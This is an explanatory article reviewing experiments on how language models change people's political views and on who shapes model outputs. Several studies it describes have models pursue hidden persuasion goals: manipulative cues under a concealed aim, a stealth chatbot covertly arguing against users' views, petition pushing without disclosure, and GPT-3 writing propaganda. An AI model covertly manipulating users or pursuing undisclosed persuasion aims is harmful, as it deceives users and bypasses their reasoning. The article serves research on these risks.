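# How Language Models Persuade Their Users, and Who Shapes What the Models Say

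## What does it mean for a language model to persuade someone, and how is it measured?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek all run on LLMs. People ask them for recipes and computer code, and sometimes about taxes, immigration or an election. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments to test whether the answers change what people think and do. In a smaller set of studies, researchers examine whether the answers' political lean comes from the company that builds the model, from governments, or from the news and other text in the training data.

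### How developers build and run a model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of developing a language model, and someone can steer the model's answers at nearly every stage. Developers first collect and filter documents from across the internet. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the model learns to predict this text and picks up grammar, facts and habits of phrasing. If most of the documents about a ruling party praise it, the model has mostly praise to learn from. In post-training, developers train the model further on example replies and on ratings of its own replies. People cannot rate every reply, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to score replies roughly as the raters would. They then use the scores to train the language model or to pick the best of several drafts. Whoever writes the examples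 or instructs the raters can push the answers toward one side of an issue.

There are two more ways to shape a model's answers once it is in use. The first is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model and that the user normally does not see. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps put one at the start of every conversation, partly to encourage behaviour such as discussing topics factually and objectively. An operator could use the same mechanism to favour a candidate. The second is web search, which many chatbots use while they compose an answer. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media in web data, points out that the open web therefore shapes answers both in training and when the user asks a question. A publisher whose pages come up in the search can reach the user without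 changing the model.

### Persuasion, manipulation and slant

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is a change in a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions that a model's words cause, by whatever means. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use the term for both rational persuasion, which appeals to evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts and so weakens people's control over what they come to believe. Other writers don't count manipulation as persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deception.

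The line between persuasion and deception is hard to draw in practice. A chatbot that cites five true facts in favour of a tax and omits five against it has stated nothing false. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, cites the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line.

Researchers can measure the use of manipulative techniques separately from their effects. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did this in nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. In one condition, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative cues. In another, it had only the hidden goal and an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive. The team found that how often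 the cues appeared did not consistently predict how much the model swayed participants. They argue that manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, because it tries to bypass the person's reasoning, but that it leads to a harmful outcome only if the person changes to their own detriment. The European Union's AI Act is narrower, banning subliminal techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

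Most persuasion studies do not distinguish between persuading someone with good evidence and persuading them with bad evidence. A ten-point shift on a survey scale counts as persuasion in both cases.

A model has a slant if its answers consistently favour one side of a contested question, whether or not anyone reads them. Most papers call this political bias, but *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the term. In statistics, bias means the distance between an estimate and the truth, so political bias would have to mean distance from neutrality, and political neutrality has no good definition. Researchers can show slant without defining neutrality, for example by showing that a model answers more warmly about a government in one language than in another.

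A model can persuade without having a slant of its own. In most experiments, researchers tell the model which side to argue, and often they balance the sides, so the results measure how well it argues, not which way it leans by default. A model could also, in principle, lean consistently one way without changing any reader's opinion.

Language models can influence their users, and developers, governments, media and others can influence the models' output. Waight, Yang and colleagues write in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026) that several studies document the persuasive potential of models, but that evidence is limited on "who or what influences the models themselves". They study state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government scripts or selects, including copies in other outlets. Researchers study how models influence users by randomising people,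 whereas they study what influences models by comparing training data, models or the languages of a prompt, and may need human participants only to judge the answers.

### The standard experiment

Nearly all the evidence on influence by models comes from survey experiments that follow one pattern. Participants, usually paid members of an online panel, read a statement about a policy and mark how far they agree, often on a slider from 0 to 100. Many studies put two or three questions about the same issue and average them, which evens out odd readings of any one wording. A computer then places each person at random in a treatment group, which talks with a model under instructions to argue for a set position, or in a control group, which does not. Afterwards everyone answers the same questions again, and the researchers compare the two groups:

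effect = average final answer in the treatment group − average final answer in the control group

Comparing each person's answers before and after would include changes that the treatment didn't cause. Reading a question twice can make someone think harder about it, and a person who has just chosen 50 may choose 55 the second time for no reason. The control group's answers shift in these ways too, so the subtraction removes these effects. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so any gap between them is due to the treatment or chance. The first round of answers is still useful because adjusting for where people started makes the estimate more precise.

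The measured effect depends on what the control group does. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group, a quarter of the participants, chatted with the model about travel. Six of the study's twelve policy topics concerned how chatbots deal with people, and merely using one might have changed opinions on those, so the travel chat served as a placebo. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their control group information cards to flip over, chosen to favour one option. Their effects therefore show what a model adds to one-sided information, and are not directly comparable with effects that other teams measured against a chat about travel.

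People who quit midway can also bias the results. If the participants most annoyed by a pushy chatbot leave, the rest of the treatment group will look more persuaded than the full group was. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after random assignment, with some sign that the losses differed between conditions. They reran the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their initial opinion, and the main results held.

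Researchers also preregister their experiments, which means that before they see the data, they file a dated public plan stating the hypotheses, the main outcome and the analysis. A large experiment allows dozens of comparisons, and a few will look impressive by luck, so readers can check the plan to see which comparison the team chose in advance. Analyses that the team thinks of later are legitimate but deserve less weight, and good papers label them "post hoc".

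In the older kind of study, the participant reads a single short text written by the model, say 200 words. In the newer kind, the participant has a conversation with the model and can object or ask for evidence, and the model replies. Most conversation studies use overt persuasion, in which the model openly argues for a position on an assigned topic. In stealth persuasion, the model argues for a position without disclosing that it is doing so, during conversations about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested stealth persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The people in their field experiment used a chatbot over weeks for their own purposes rather than to discuss assigned topics.

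Studies also measure different outcomes. Some ask people to report their opinion on a slider a minute after the chat. Akbulut and colleagues added tasks in which participants could commit to an action in principle and then put money behind it. To learn whether a change lasts, researchers survey participants again days or weeks later and repeat the comparison between groups. In a side test by Velez and colleagues, participants whose chatbot was instructed to praise social media ended up more favourable to it than those who got a balanced account, and about 60% of that gap remained three weeks later. Some participants never answer the second survey, so the cleanest estimates of durability use only people who answered both.

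### How to read an effect size

Suppose 2,000 people take part in an experiment on free bus travel, split evenly between a treatment group and a control group. After the chats, average support on a 100-point scale is 52 in the treatment group and 46 in the control group, so the effect is 6 points.

Other studies may use a five-point or seven-point scale, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If the SD in the bus example is 30, the effect is 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2 SD. That SD is realistic. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) measured attitudes with three 0–100 sliders and reported an SD of about 26 before a persuasive chat and 27 after it. On an issue where opinions cluster tightly, with an SD of 15, the same 6-point shift would be 0.4 SD, so a larger effect in SD doesn't always mean that people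 changed their answers more.

Chance makes the estimate uncertain. With 1,000 people in each group and an SD of 30, the 95% confidence interval (the usual measure of that uncertainty) runs from about 3.4 to 8.6 points. With only 100 in each group, it would run from about −2 to 14, which includes zero, so the chat might have had no effect.

An average also doesn't show how many people changed their views. An average shift of 6 points could mean that everyone moved by 6, or that one person in ten moved by 60 and the rest didn't move. For a sense of scale, Simon compares a 10-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

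"Percentage points" can refer either to positions on a 0–100 scale or to the share of people who hold a view, and the same conversation can produce quite different numbers on the two measures. In a study by Velez and colleagues, participants answered three questions about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, on five-point scales. A single overt conversation moved their ratings by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 scale points, about 12% of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top. In a post hoc analysis, the team treated one of the questions as a ballot, counting support as a yes and everything else as a no, and found that the same conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. A small change in ratings can change many votes if many people start close to the cutoff between no and yes.

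Outside a paid survey, many people in the treatment group never receive the treatment. Suppose that only half of the treatment group in the bus example had received the message, that their average rose by 6 points, and that the others' average did not change. The whole group's average would then be 49, compared with 46 in the control group, an effect of 3 points. Researchers call this the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone in the treatment group, whether or not they received the treatment.

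Dropping the people whom the message missed could bias the result. Randomisation makes only the whole groups comparable, and people who open a political chat probably differ from those who ignore it, perhaps in how much they care about politics. It is safer to estimate the effect on the people reached by dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the share reached, here 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6. This assumes that being in the treatment group changed nothing for people who never got the message, and that nobody who missed the message in the treatment group would have received it in the control group.

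Velez and colleagues did this with their stealth chatbot, which argued against each user's view on basic income when a conversation offered an opening. The intent-to-treat effect after eight weeks was 0.034 SD. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points, and dividing the effect by that increase gives 0.068 SD for the people the treatment reached. The smaller figure estimates the average effect of such a policy across all users, while the larger one estimates the effect of the conversations on those who had them.

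Relative increases cause the most confusion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that post-training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, meaning that its effect on opinion can be up to 51% larger than it was without that training. It does not mean that 51 people in 100 changed their minds or that opinion moved by 51 points. If the chatbot in the bus example became 51% more persuasive, its effect would grow from 6 points to about 9, and average support in the treatment group would be 55 instead of 52. If its original effect were 2 points, the same 51% increase would add about 1 point.

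## Can a message written by a model change a reader's mind?

A short message written by a model can change readers' opinions, usually by a few points on a 100-point scale. In most of the early comparisons, a message written by an ordinary person changed opinions about as much. Researchers ran many of these experiments between 2021 and 2023, using models that developers have since replaced. Later studies of persuasion in conversation built on this work.

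### Models against ordinary writers

Palmer and Spirling (2024) collected arguments for and against positions in US politics from a language model and from crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks. They then had other crowdworkers judge which arguments were stronger. The model's arguments did at least as well as the human ones, but when the judges were told who had written each argument, they tended to favor the human ones.

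In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) measured readers' opinions, since a reader can admire an argument without changing their mind. They ran three preregistered experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022, using OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For the first, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages of about 200 words in favour of a total ban on smoking in public places. Ordinary people wrote another 50 from the same instructions, with a $100 bonus for the most persuasive. Each participant read one of these messages or, in the control group, a text on an unrelated topic such as the history of skiing.

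The model's messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.6 points compared with the control group, and the human messages raised it by 3.4. For an assault weapons ban, a much more partisan issue, the effects were 1.8 points for the model and 2.4 for the humans. The gap between model and human authors was not statistically significant in either experiment. The third experiment had no human writers. The model's messages on a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration moved support by about 3 points on average.

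In an exploratory analysis of the first two experiments, the model's messages worked better on people who identified strongly as Democrats and on people who already supported the policy. So part of the average effect came from existing supporters becoming more supportive, which is less useful to a campaign that needs new supporters.

### Models against propagandists

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared articles written by GPT-3 with articles that propagandists had published. They took six English-language articles from covert campaigns originating in Iran or Russia, on subjects such as US drone strikes and sanctions on Syria. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating each article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style, and had it write three new articles per topic. In December 2021, 8,221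 US adults each rated how far they agreed with the main claims of four of the six original articles without reading them, as a control. They then read articles on the other two topics and rated those claims too.

The claim was accepted by 24.4% of people who had read nothing on the topic, 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda, and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. These figures are percentages of people, whereas Bai and colleagues reported points on a scale. Many of the claims also concerned facts about which few readers are likely to have had a settled view, such as whether Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. An article that asserts something unfamiliar can probably change people's views much more than an argument about guns can.

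With a little human help, GPT-3's articles became about as persuasive as the original propaganda. Two of the 18 articles had failed to make the intended claim, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%, no longer statistically different from the figure for the original propaganda. Cleaning up the prompt, as a fluent English speaker might, raised agreement to 46.4%. With the cleaner prompt and only the best of the three articles on each topic, it reached 52.7%, higher than for the real propaganda. That last figure somewhat overstates what a propagandist could expect, because the team chose the best articles by how readers in the experiment responded to them, and some will have ranked highest by luck. A propagandist would have to guess which articles were best or pay for a trial audience.

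Propagandists have since adopted these tools. *Generative propaganda* studied a state-backed website that began using AI and found that the tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects. Propagandists who already write well enough may benefit mainly from being able to publish more.

### Models against professional consultants

The human writers in the smoking and gun experiments were amateurs. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recruited eight US political consultants and compared their messages with GPT-4's. The messages, each under about 200 words, argued for or against the claims that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. The 4,955 participants were about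 half Democrats and half Republicans, and those outside the control group read one message on each issue.

On average, GPT-4's messages moved readers 3.0 points further than the consultants' messages when arguing for the claims and 2.4 points further when arguing against them. Nearly all of the advantage came from right-leaning messages. GPT-4 was 4.1 points ahead when arguing that elections are rigged, 3.4 ahead when arguing for deportations and 6.3 ahead when arguing against vaccine mandates. On left-leaning messages, the differences were small and not statistically significant.

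All eight consultants were Democrats, because the team had trouble recruiting conservatives. The researchers checked whether the consultants had put less effort into positions they disliked, and found that those messages were about as long as the others. But length is a weak test of effort, and someone can work hard on an argument and still write it badly because they don't sympathize with it. The left-leaning messages are the fairer comparison, and the result for those was a tie.

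Even the tie is based on only three consultant messages per position. The consultants may seldom write in this format, and they worked without the colleagues and weeks of preparation that a real campaign might give them. GPT-4 had only a one-paragraph prompt and no chance to test its drafts, so a determined user could probably have got more persuasive messages from it too.

### How the wording differs

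Messages written by models and by people had similar effects, but their prose was rather different. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, readers rated whoever wrote the model's messages as better informed, more logical and less angry, and the human writers as more inclined to tell vivid stories. The models almost never wrote "I", while people used it fairly often to bring in their own experience.

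*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) compared the language of model-written and human-written arguments, using data from a test that Anthropic published in 2024. In that test, arguments by the company's Claude 3 Opus on a range of claims showed no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness from human-written ones. Claude's arguments were harder to read, at a US school grade level of 13.3 compared with 12.2 for the human-written arguments, and used a more varied vocabulary. They also contained more moral language, with an average score of 12.1 compared with 9.9, while the emotional tone was practically the same.

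The extra difficulty is puzzling because much earlier research links easy reading with persuasion. Carrasco-Farré suggests that readers may take difficulty as a sign of substance, or that the moral language makes up for it. The data cannot show whether either explanation is right, because nobody varied the wording while holding everything else fixed. The differences may also be less certain than the paper's significance tests imply. Every word count it reports is a multiple of three, which suggests that the analysis counted each argument three times, once for each of three readers.

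*AutoPersuade* (2024) tests more directly what causes an argument to persuade. It collected a large set of arguments, had people rate how persuasive they were, and used a statistical model to identify the features that affected the ratings. It then predicted how persuasive new arguments would be and checked the predictions with human readers. The arguments were about veganism, so the same features may not make arguments about taxes or immigration persuasive.

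Readers do not seem able to use the differences in wording to tell when a model wrote a message. In late 2022, about 5% of the people who read a model's message in the gun experiment thought that an AI had written it. Suspicion was more common a year later, when Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues found that over 22% of people who read GPT-4's messages thought an AI had written them, but 25% of those who read only the consultants' messages also thought they were reading an AI's work.

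### Messages tailored to the reader

A model can write a different message for every reader at almost no cost, and much of the early worry about political persuasion was about this ability. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested it with 8,587 people in the US. Participants first reported ten attributes, including age, religion, occupation and party. For most of them, a web application passed between one and nine of these attributes to GPT-4, which immediately wrote a message of about 200 words. Others read a generic message, or one that GPT-4 had tailored to attributes they didn't have. A control group read nothing.

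The effects below are in points on a 100-point scale, compared with the control group.

| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Generic | Tailored to wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| China sanctions | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| NATO support | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the generic message was slightly more persuasive than the tailored one, but the difference could be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 more of the reader's attributes didn't make its messages detectably more persuasive. Support for renewable energy hardly changed under any condition, probably because it was already very high.

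On NATO, correctly tailored messages were 4.7 points more persuasive than wrongly tailored ones but 2.8 points less persuasive than the generic message. If the researchers had compared only the two kinds of tailoring, they would have reported a success on this issue, even though a campaign would have done better to send everyone the generic message.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on an issue may be much the same for everybody. Another possibility is that GPT-4 wrote to a crude stereotype of, say, older religious Democrats. The experiment with the consultants offers some support for this. When GPT-4 was told to argue in the language and beliefs of one party, its messages did not persuade readers from that party significantly better overall than its plain ones. Participants identified the party it was imitating only 46% of the time. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025),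 in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Other researchers have found that tailoring messages to the reader makes them more persuasive. Carrasco-Farré describes four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants in all, in which personalised messages from a model were more persuasive than non-personalised ones in marketing and politics. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) examined political ads matched to the reader. A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), found that ads matched to a reader's personality kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

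Personality may be a better guide to what persuades someone than age or party. Teeny and Matz cautioned against reading too much into the GPT-4 result. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that the result, which came from one model and one style of prompt, does not rule out AI making personalised persuasion more effective. The result does count against the strong early fear that a list of voters' demographic details would be enough to make a model's messages unusually powerful.

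In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Tessler and colleagues gave a model nearly the reverse of this task by having it draft statements that a group of people with differing opinions could all agree on. Success meant finding common ground within the group, so the experiment does not measure how far a model can move readers toward a side someone else has chosen.

### Why the results disagree

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between models and people, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It included the experiments on policy messages and on propaganda, but not the one with consultants. The average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 SD in the models' favor, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

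This pooled result is the best single piece of evidence for rough parity, but its interval is wide compared with the effects of the messages themselves. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 27, its upper end is an advantage of about 2.5 points for models. A typical policy message by a person moved readers by only about 3 points, so the result is consistent with models being nearly twice as persuasive as people on such issues, or somewhat less persuasive.

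The 12 results behind the average also vary a lot. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of this variation reflects real differences between the studies and the rest is due to chance. One reason for the differences is that the studies measured different things. Some measured support for a policy, and others had people rate how effective a message was, which can overstate its influence. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had models and paid human persuaders try to steer people's answers in a quiz.

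The studies also compared models with different kinds of people: crowdworkers with a few minutes to spare, state propagandists writing in a second language, and people with a financial stake in the outcome. Each result measures a model only against the people in that comparison, so a model can look strong because they were weak persuaders.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement statistically. The choice of language model, the format and the topic made no significant difference individually, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In the combined analysis, conversations were much more persuasive than single messages. But, as the paper warns, a statistical model with six coefficients can fit 12 data points closely without having found a real effect. The statistical model also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, other things being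 equal, which is hard to believe.

The models and the format changed together across these studies. All five results for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from single messages, and all three results for Claude models came from conversations. The earliest studies tended to favor human writers, and the running average rose to about zero as newer studies were added. Better models or the switch to conversation could explain that rise.

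The evidence on whether newer models write more persuasive single messages is mixed. In its 2024 test, Anthropic found that each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the one before, among both its small and its large models. Size alone seems to matter less. In a study described in a Bocconi University article, even modestly sized open-source models could rival both the leading models of the time and human writers. Bai and colleagues compared GPT-3's messages about smoking with ones that GPT-4 wrote a year later from the same prompt, and found the language very similar. They expected the effects they had found to persist with newer models, but did not test the new messages on readers.

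## How far does a conversation with a model move people?

In experiments that ended in May 2026, a text conversation lasting about 15 minutes moved British adults' views on policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The messages that Bai and colleagues tested in 2022 moved Americans by about 3 points. Newer models, different issues and a different country all contribute to that gap, so the switch from messages to conversation doesn't account for all of it. Still, the largest effects in this field come from conversations, and researchers have now compared them with the efforts of some very good human persuaders.

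### Early experiments

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) shaped much of the research on this question. The researchers asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it, and the evidence for it, in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory with some participants over three rounds of conversation, and discussed something unrelated with a control group. The conversations about the theory cut belief in it by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. The 20% is relative to where people started, so someone who began at 80 on the 100-point belief scale would have dropped to 64 and still leaned toward believing.

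A sixteen-point shift is larger than most experiments on policy have produced, and arguing against conspiracy theories probably suited a model. Each participant told it exactly which evidence they relied on, and a well-read opponent can often answer a factual claim, such as one about the temperature at which steel weakens. Opinions about immigration or taxes rest partly on values, which are harder to answer with facts. In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

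For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran short online debates. They paired 300 participants with 300 human opponents and another 300 with GPT-4, and gave each pair a topic, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. According to Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating*, in some debates the debaters, human or machine, also received basic facts about their opponent, including age, sex, ethnicity, employment and political affiliation.

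People who debated GPT-4 when it had this information had 81% higher odds of moving toward their opponent's side than people who debated a human. An 81% increase in the odds is smaller than it sounds, since it would raise a 50% chance to 64%. Without the information, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than a human, and having it did not detectably help human debaters.

This seems to conflict with Hackenburg and Margetts's finding that GPT-4's tailored messages worked no better than generic ones. Personal details may be more useful in a debate, where the model can adjust to the other person's replies. But the experiment didn't establish that they helped. The result was clear when GPT-4 had personal details and unclear when it didn't, which doesn't show that the two results differ, and 300 people split between the two conditions were too few to settle the question.

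Argyle and colleagues used models to test an older idea, that people change their minds more when they work through an argument actively than when they just receive it. If so, a conversation should persuade people more than a message does. Their models argued against participants' existing views in four ways, some of them interactive. All four changed participants' attitudes and raised their support for candidates who held the view the model argued for. But the interactive versions were not much more persuasive than a single generic message.

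In the larger British experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by contrast, conversations moved opinion 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model did. This result deserves more weight because the sample was bigger and the models were newer, but the disagreement between the studies suggests that the gain from conversation depends on how the model uses it. Conversation may add little if the chatbot mostly asks people what they think, but a good deal if it answers every objection with several new facts.

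### Voters and candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 2,300 people in the US, 1,500 in Canada and 2,100 in Poland to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election in 2024 or 2025. Talking with the model moved voters who had favoured the other side 3 to 10 points toward its candidate. David Rand, who worked on the study, discussed it in *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), an episode of the podcast Scaling Laws.

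The effects were smaller in the US than in Canada and Poland. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters only about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved around 10 points. Americans had probably already heard most of what there was to say about their two candidates, so a chatbot had less to add.

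Political advertising usually has smaller effects than this. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on US campaign ads. On average, an ad changed a candidate's favourability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale (about 1 point on a 100-point scale) and vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the effects of the election chatbots as several times those of typical ads, and the figures support this. But an ad takes about 30 seconds, while the conversations took several minutes and the participants were paid for their attention, so the chatbots' advantage per minute of a voter's time is much smaller and may not exist.

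Much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. The voter study and the *Levers* paper appeared in the same week and, as Stafford points out in *Language models are persuasive*, share some authors. But a separate team, Velez and colleagues, got a similar result on policy in the US. Their single overt conversation about basic income moved ratings by about 12% of the length of the scale, close to the 13 points in the British experiments.

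### Against expert persuaders

In most earlier comparisons, the human persuaders were online workers with little reason to try hard. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against stronger human persuaders in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

The first three experiments measured opinions. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten statements about British policy, each of which paired a proposal with a drawback. One called for a higher state pension age, even though this would keep more people with tough jobs at work until they are nearly 70. Each participant then had a text chat of up to ten turns with a human persuader or a model, without being told which. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political subject. The persuading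 models were versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, and the team told all of them to rely on facts and evidence.

Four groups of people competed with the models:

- 132 ordinary online workers, who earned £12 an hour, plus £10 if they finished in the top tenth.
- 87 winners of a persuasion tournament. The team had 1,154 online workers compete over four rounds and 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth of them.
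- 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. They chose the ten policy statements by vote, picking those they expected to argue best, and spent an average of eight paid hours on research.
- 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had a median of about 10,000 conversations behind them. They earned £140 an hour and saw the issues a week in advance.

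The best performers among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers won prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how their effect compared with the models'.

The effects in the table are in points on a 100-point scale. The models' own effect, compared with the control group, was 12.9 points.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | The models' lead (95% interval) |
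|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The team revised the paper in November 2026, and all four leads stayed as they had been in the June version.

Talent and practice mattered, since the debaters had nearly twice the effect of the ordinary workers. The canvassers, despite their experience, did no better than people who had won an online tournament three weeks after first trying the task. But canvassers normally work face to face, and much of what they know about tone and timing may not help them in a text conversation.

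Because an average could hide a few people who were as good as a model, the team estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments. The best was a debater at 9.9 points, 4 points below the models' average in those experiments. Each person had held only a dozen or two conversations, so the raw scores were noisy. The statistical method pulled them toward the average of the person's group, which makes an unusually good persuader harder to detect. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were nominally above the models' at the usual significance threshold. Chance alone would have produced about 16 if the persuaders had been equal to the models.

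The models led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Their lead was largest among people who disagreed with the statement at the start. It was 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, compared with 3.7 for someone at the 75th. Part of this may be that people who already agree have less room to move, whoever talks to them. This pattern is more useful to a campaign than the reverse would be, because a campaign needs to win over people who disagree. In the earlier study by Bai and colleagues, by contrast, written messages worked best on people who already supported the policy.

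More participants dropped out when they had a human partner than when they had a model. The models still kept their lead over humans when Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated it with bounds that allow for selective dropout.

Some of the experiment's rules probably held the human persuaders back. The platform blocked copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-written text, so the persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers. They also couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaign volunteer who texts voters has neither restriction. In addition, the participants were talking to strangers, and a friend or family doctor might well persuade them better than a debating champion.

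### Coaching the debaters and slowing the models

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back to train against the models that had beaten them. In two four-hour sessions, they used a tool that let them chat with the models and read the models' instructions. The tool also showed them transcripts of their own conversations, how far each conversation had moved the other person, and what a model would have written in their place at any point.

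The debaters then argued the same issues again for the same prizes. They wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable factual claims, up from about 3 per conversation to between 4 and 5. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. Compared only with the models in the same experiment, they were 6.0 points behind before the coaching and 4.1 behind after it.

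In the same experiment, the team held some of the models to an average of about 51 words per reply and made them wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. In the first experiment, a debater's typical reply had been 54 words long and had taken about a minute and a half, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second. Over six replies, that comes to about 320 words from the debater and 1,760 from the model.

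The slowed models were no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. The difference between them was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, while models without the limits were 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed ones. Participants who chatted with a slowed model felt they had learned less and rated its arguments as weaker, but found it more humanlike.

This is fairly direct evidence that the models win by saying more in the time available, since the team changed how much they said and kept the models and their basic instructions the same. It is less certain why saying more helps. Hackenburg and colleagues think the reason is that it adds facts. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed ones about 12, and across all the groups, human and machine, those that made more claims were more persuasive. But the slowed models still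 made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and were no more persuasive, so the debaters must have persuaded people more with each claim or by some other means.

The results from the slowed models also give some idea of what to expect outside text chat. Speaking 294 words takes about two minutes, so a model that phones voters would lose much of its advantage in how much it can say. The team did not test voice, and the few studies on other subjects suggest that video adds only a little to the effect of political text.

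### Signatures and donations

The main outcome in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) was whether people signed a real petition, which takes more effort and commitment than moving a slider on a survey. In two preregistered experiments, 14,779 UK adults talked with a model about one of eight petitions, on causes such as child poverty, facial recognition, the voting system and the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the models to get participants to sign without revealing that aim. The control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and submitted the form.

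The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used newer models, instructions designed to prompt action, and a partly different set of petitions, and any of these may have caused the larger effect. In the first experiment, participants could also give part of their payment to the organisation behind the petition, and those who had talked about the petition gave 8 pence more on average.

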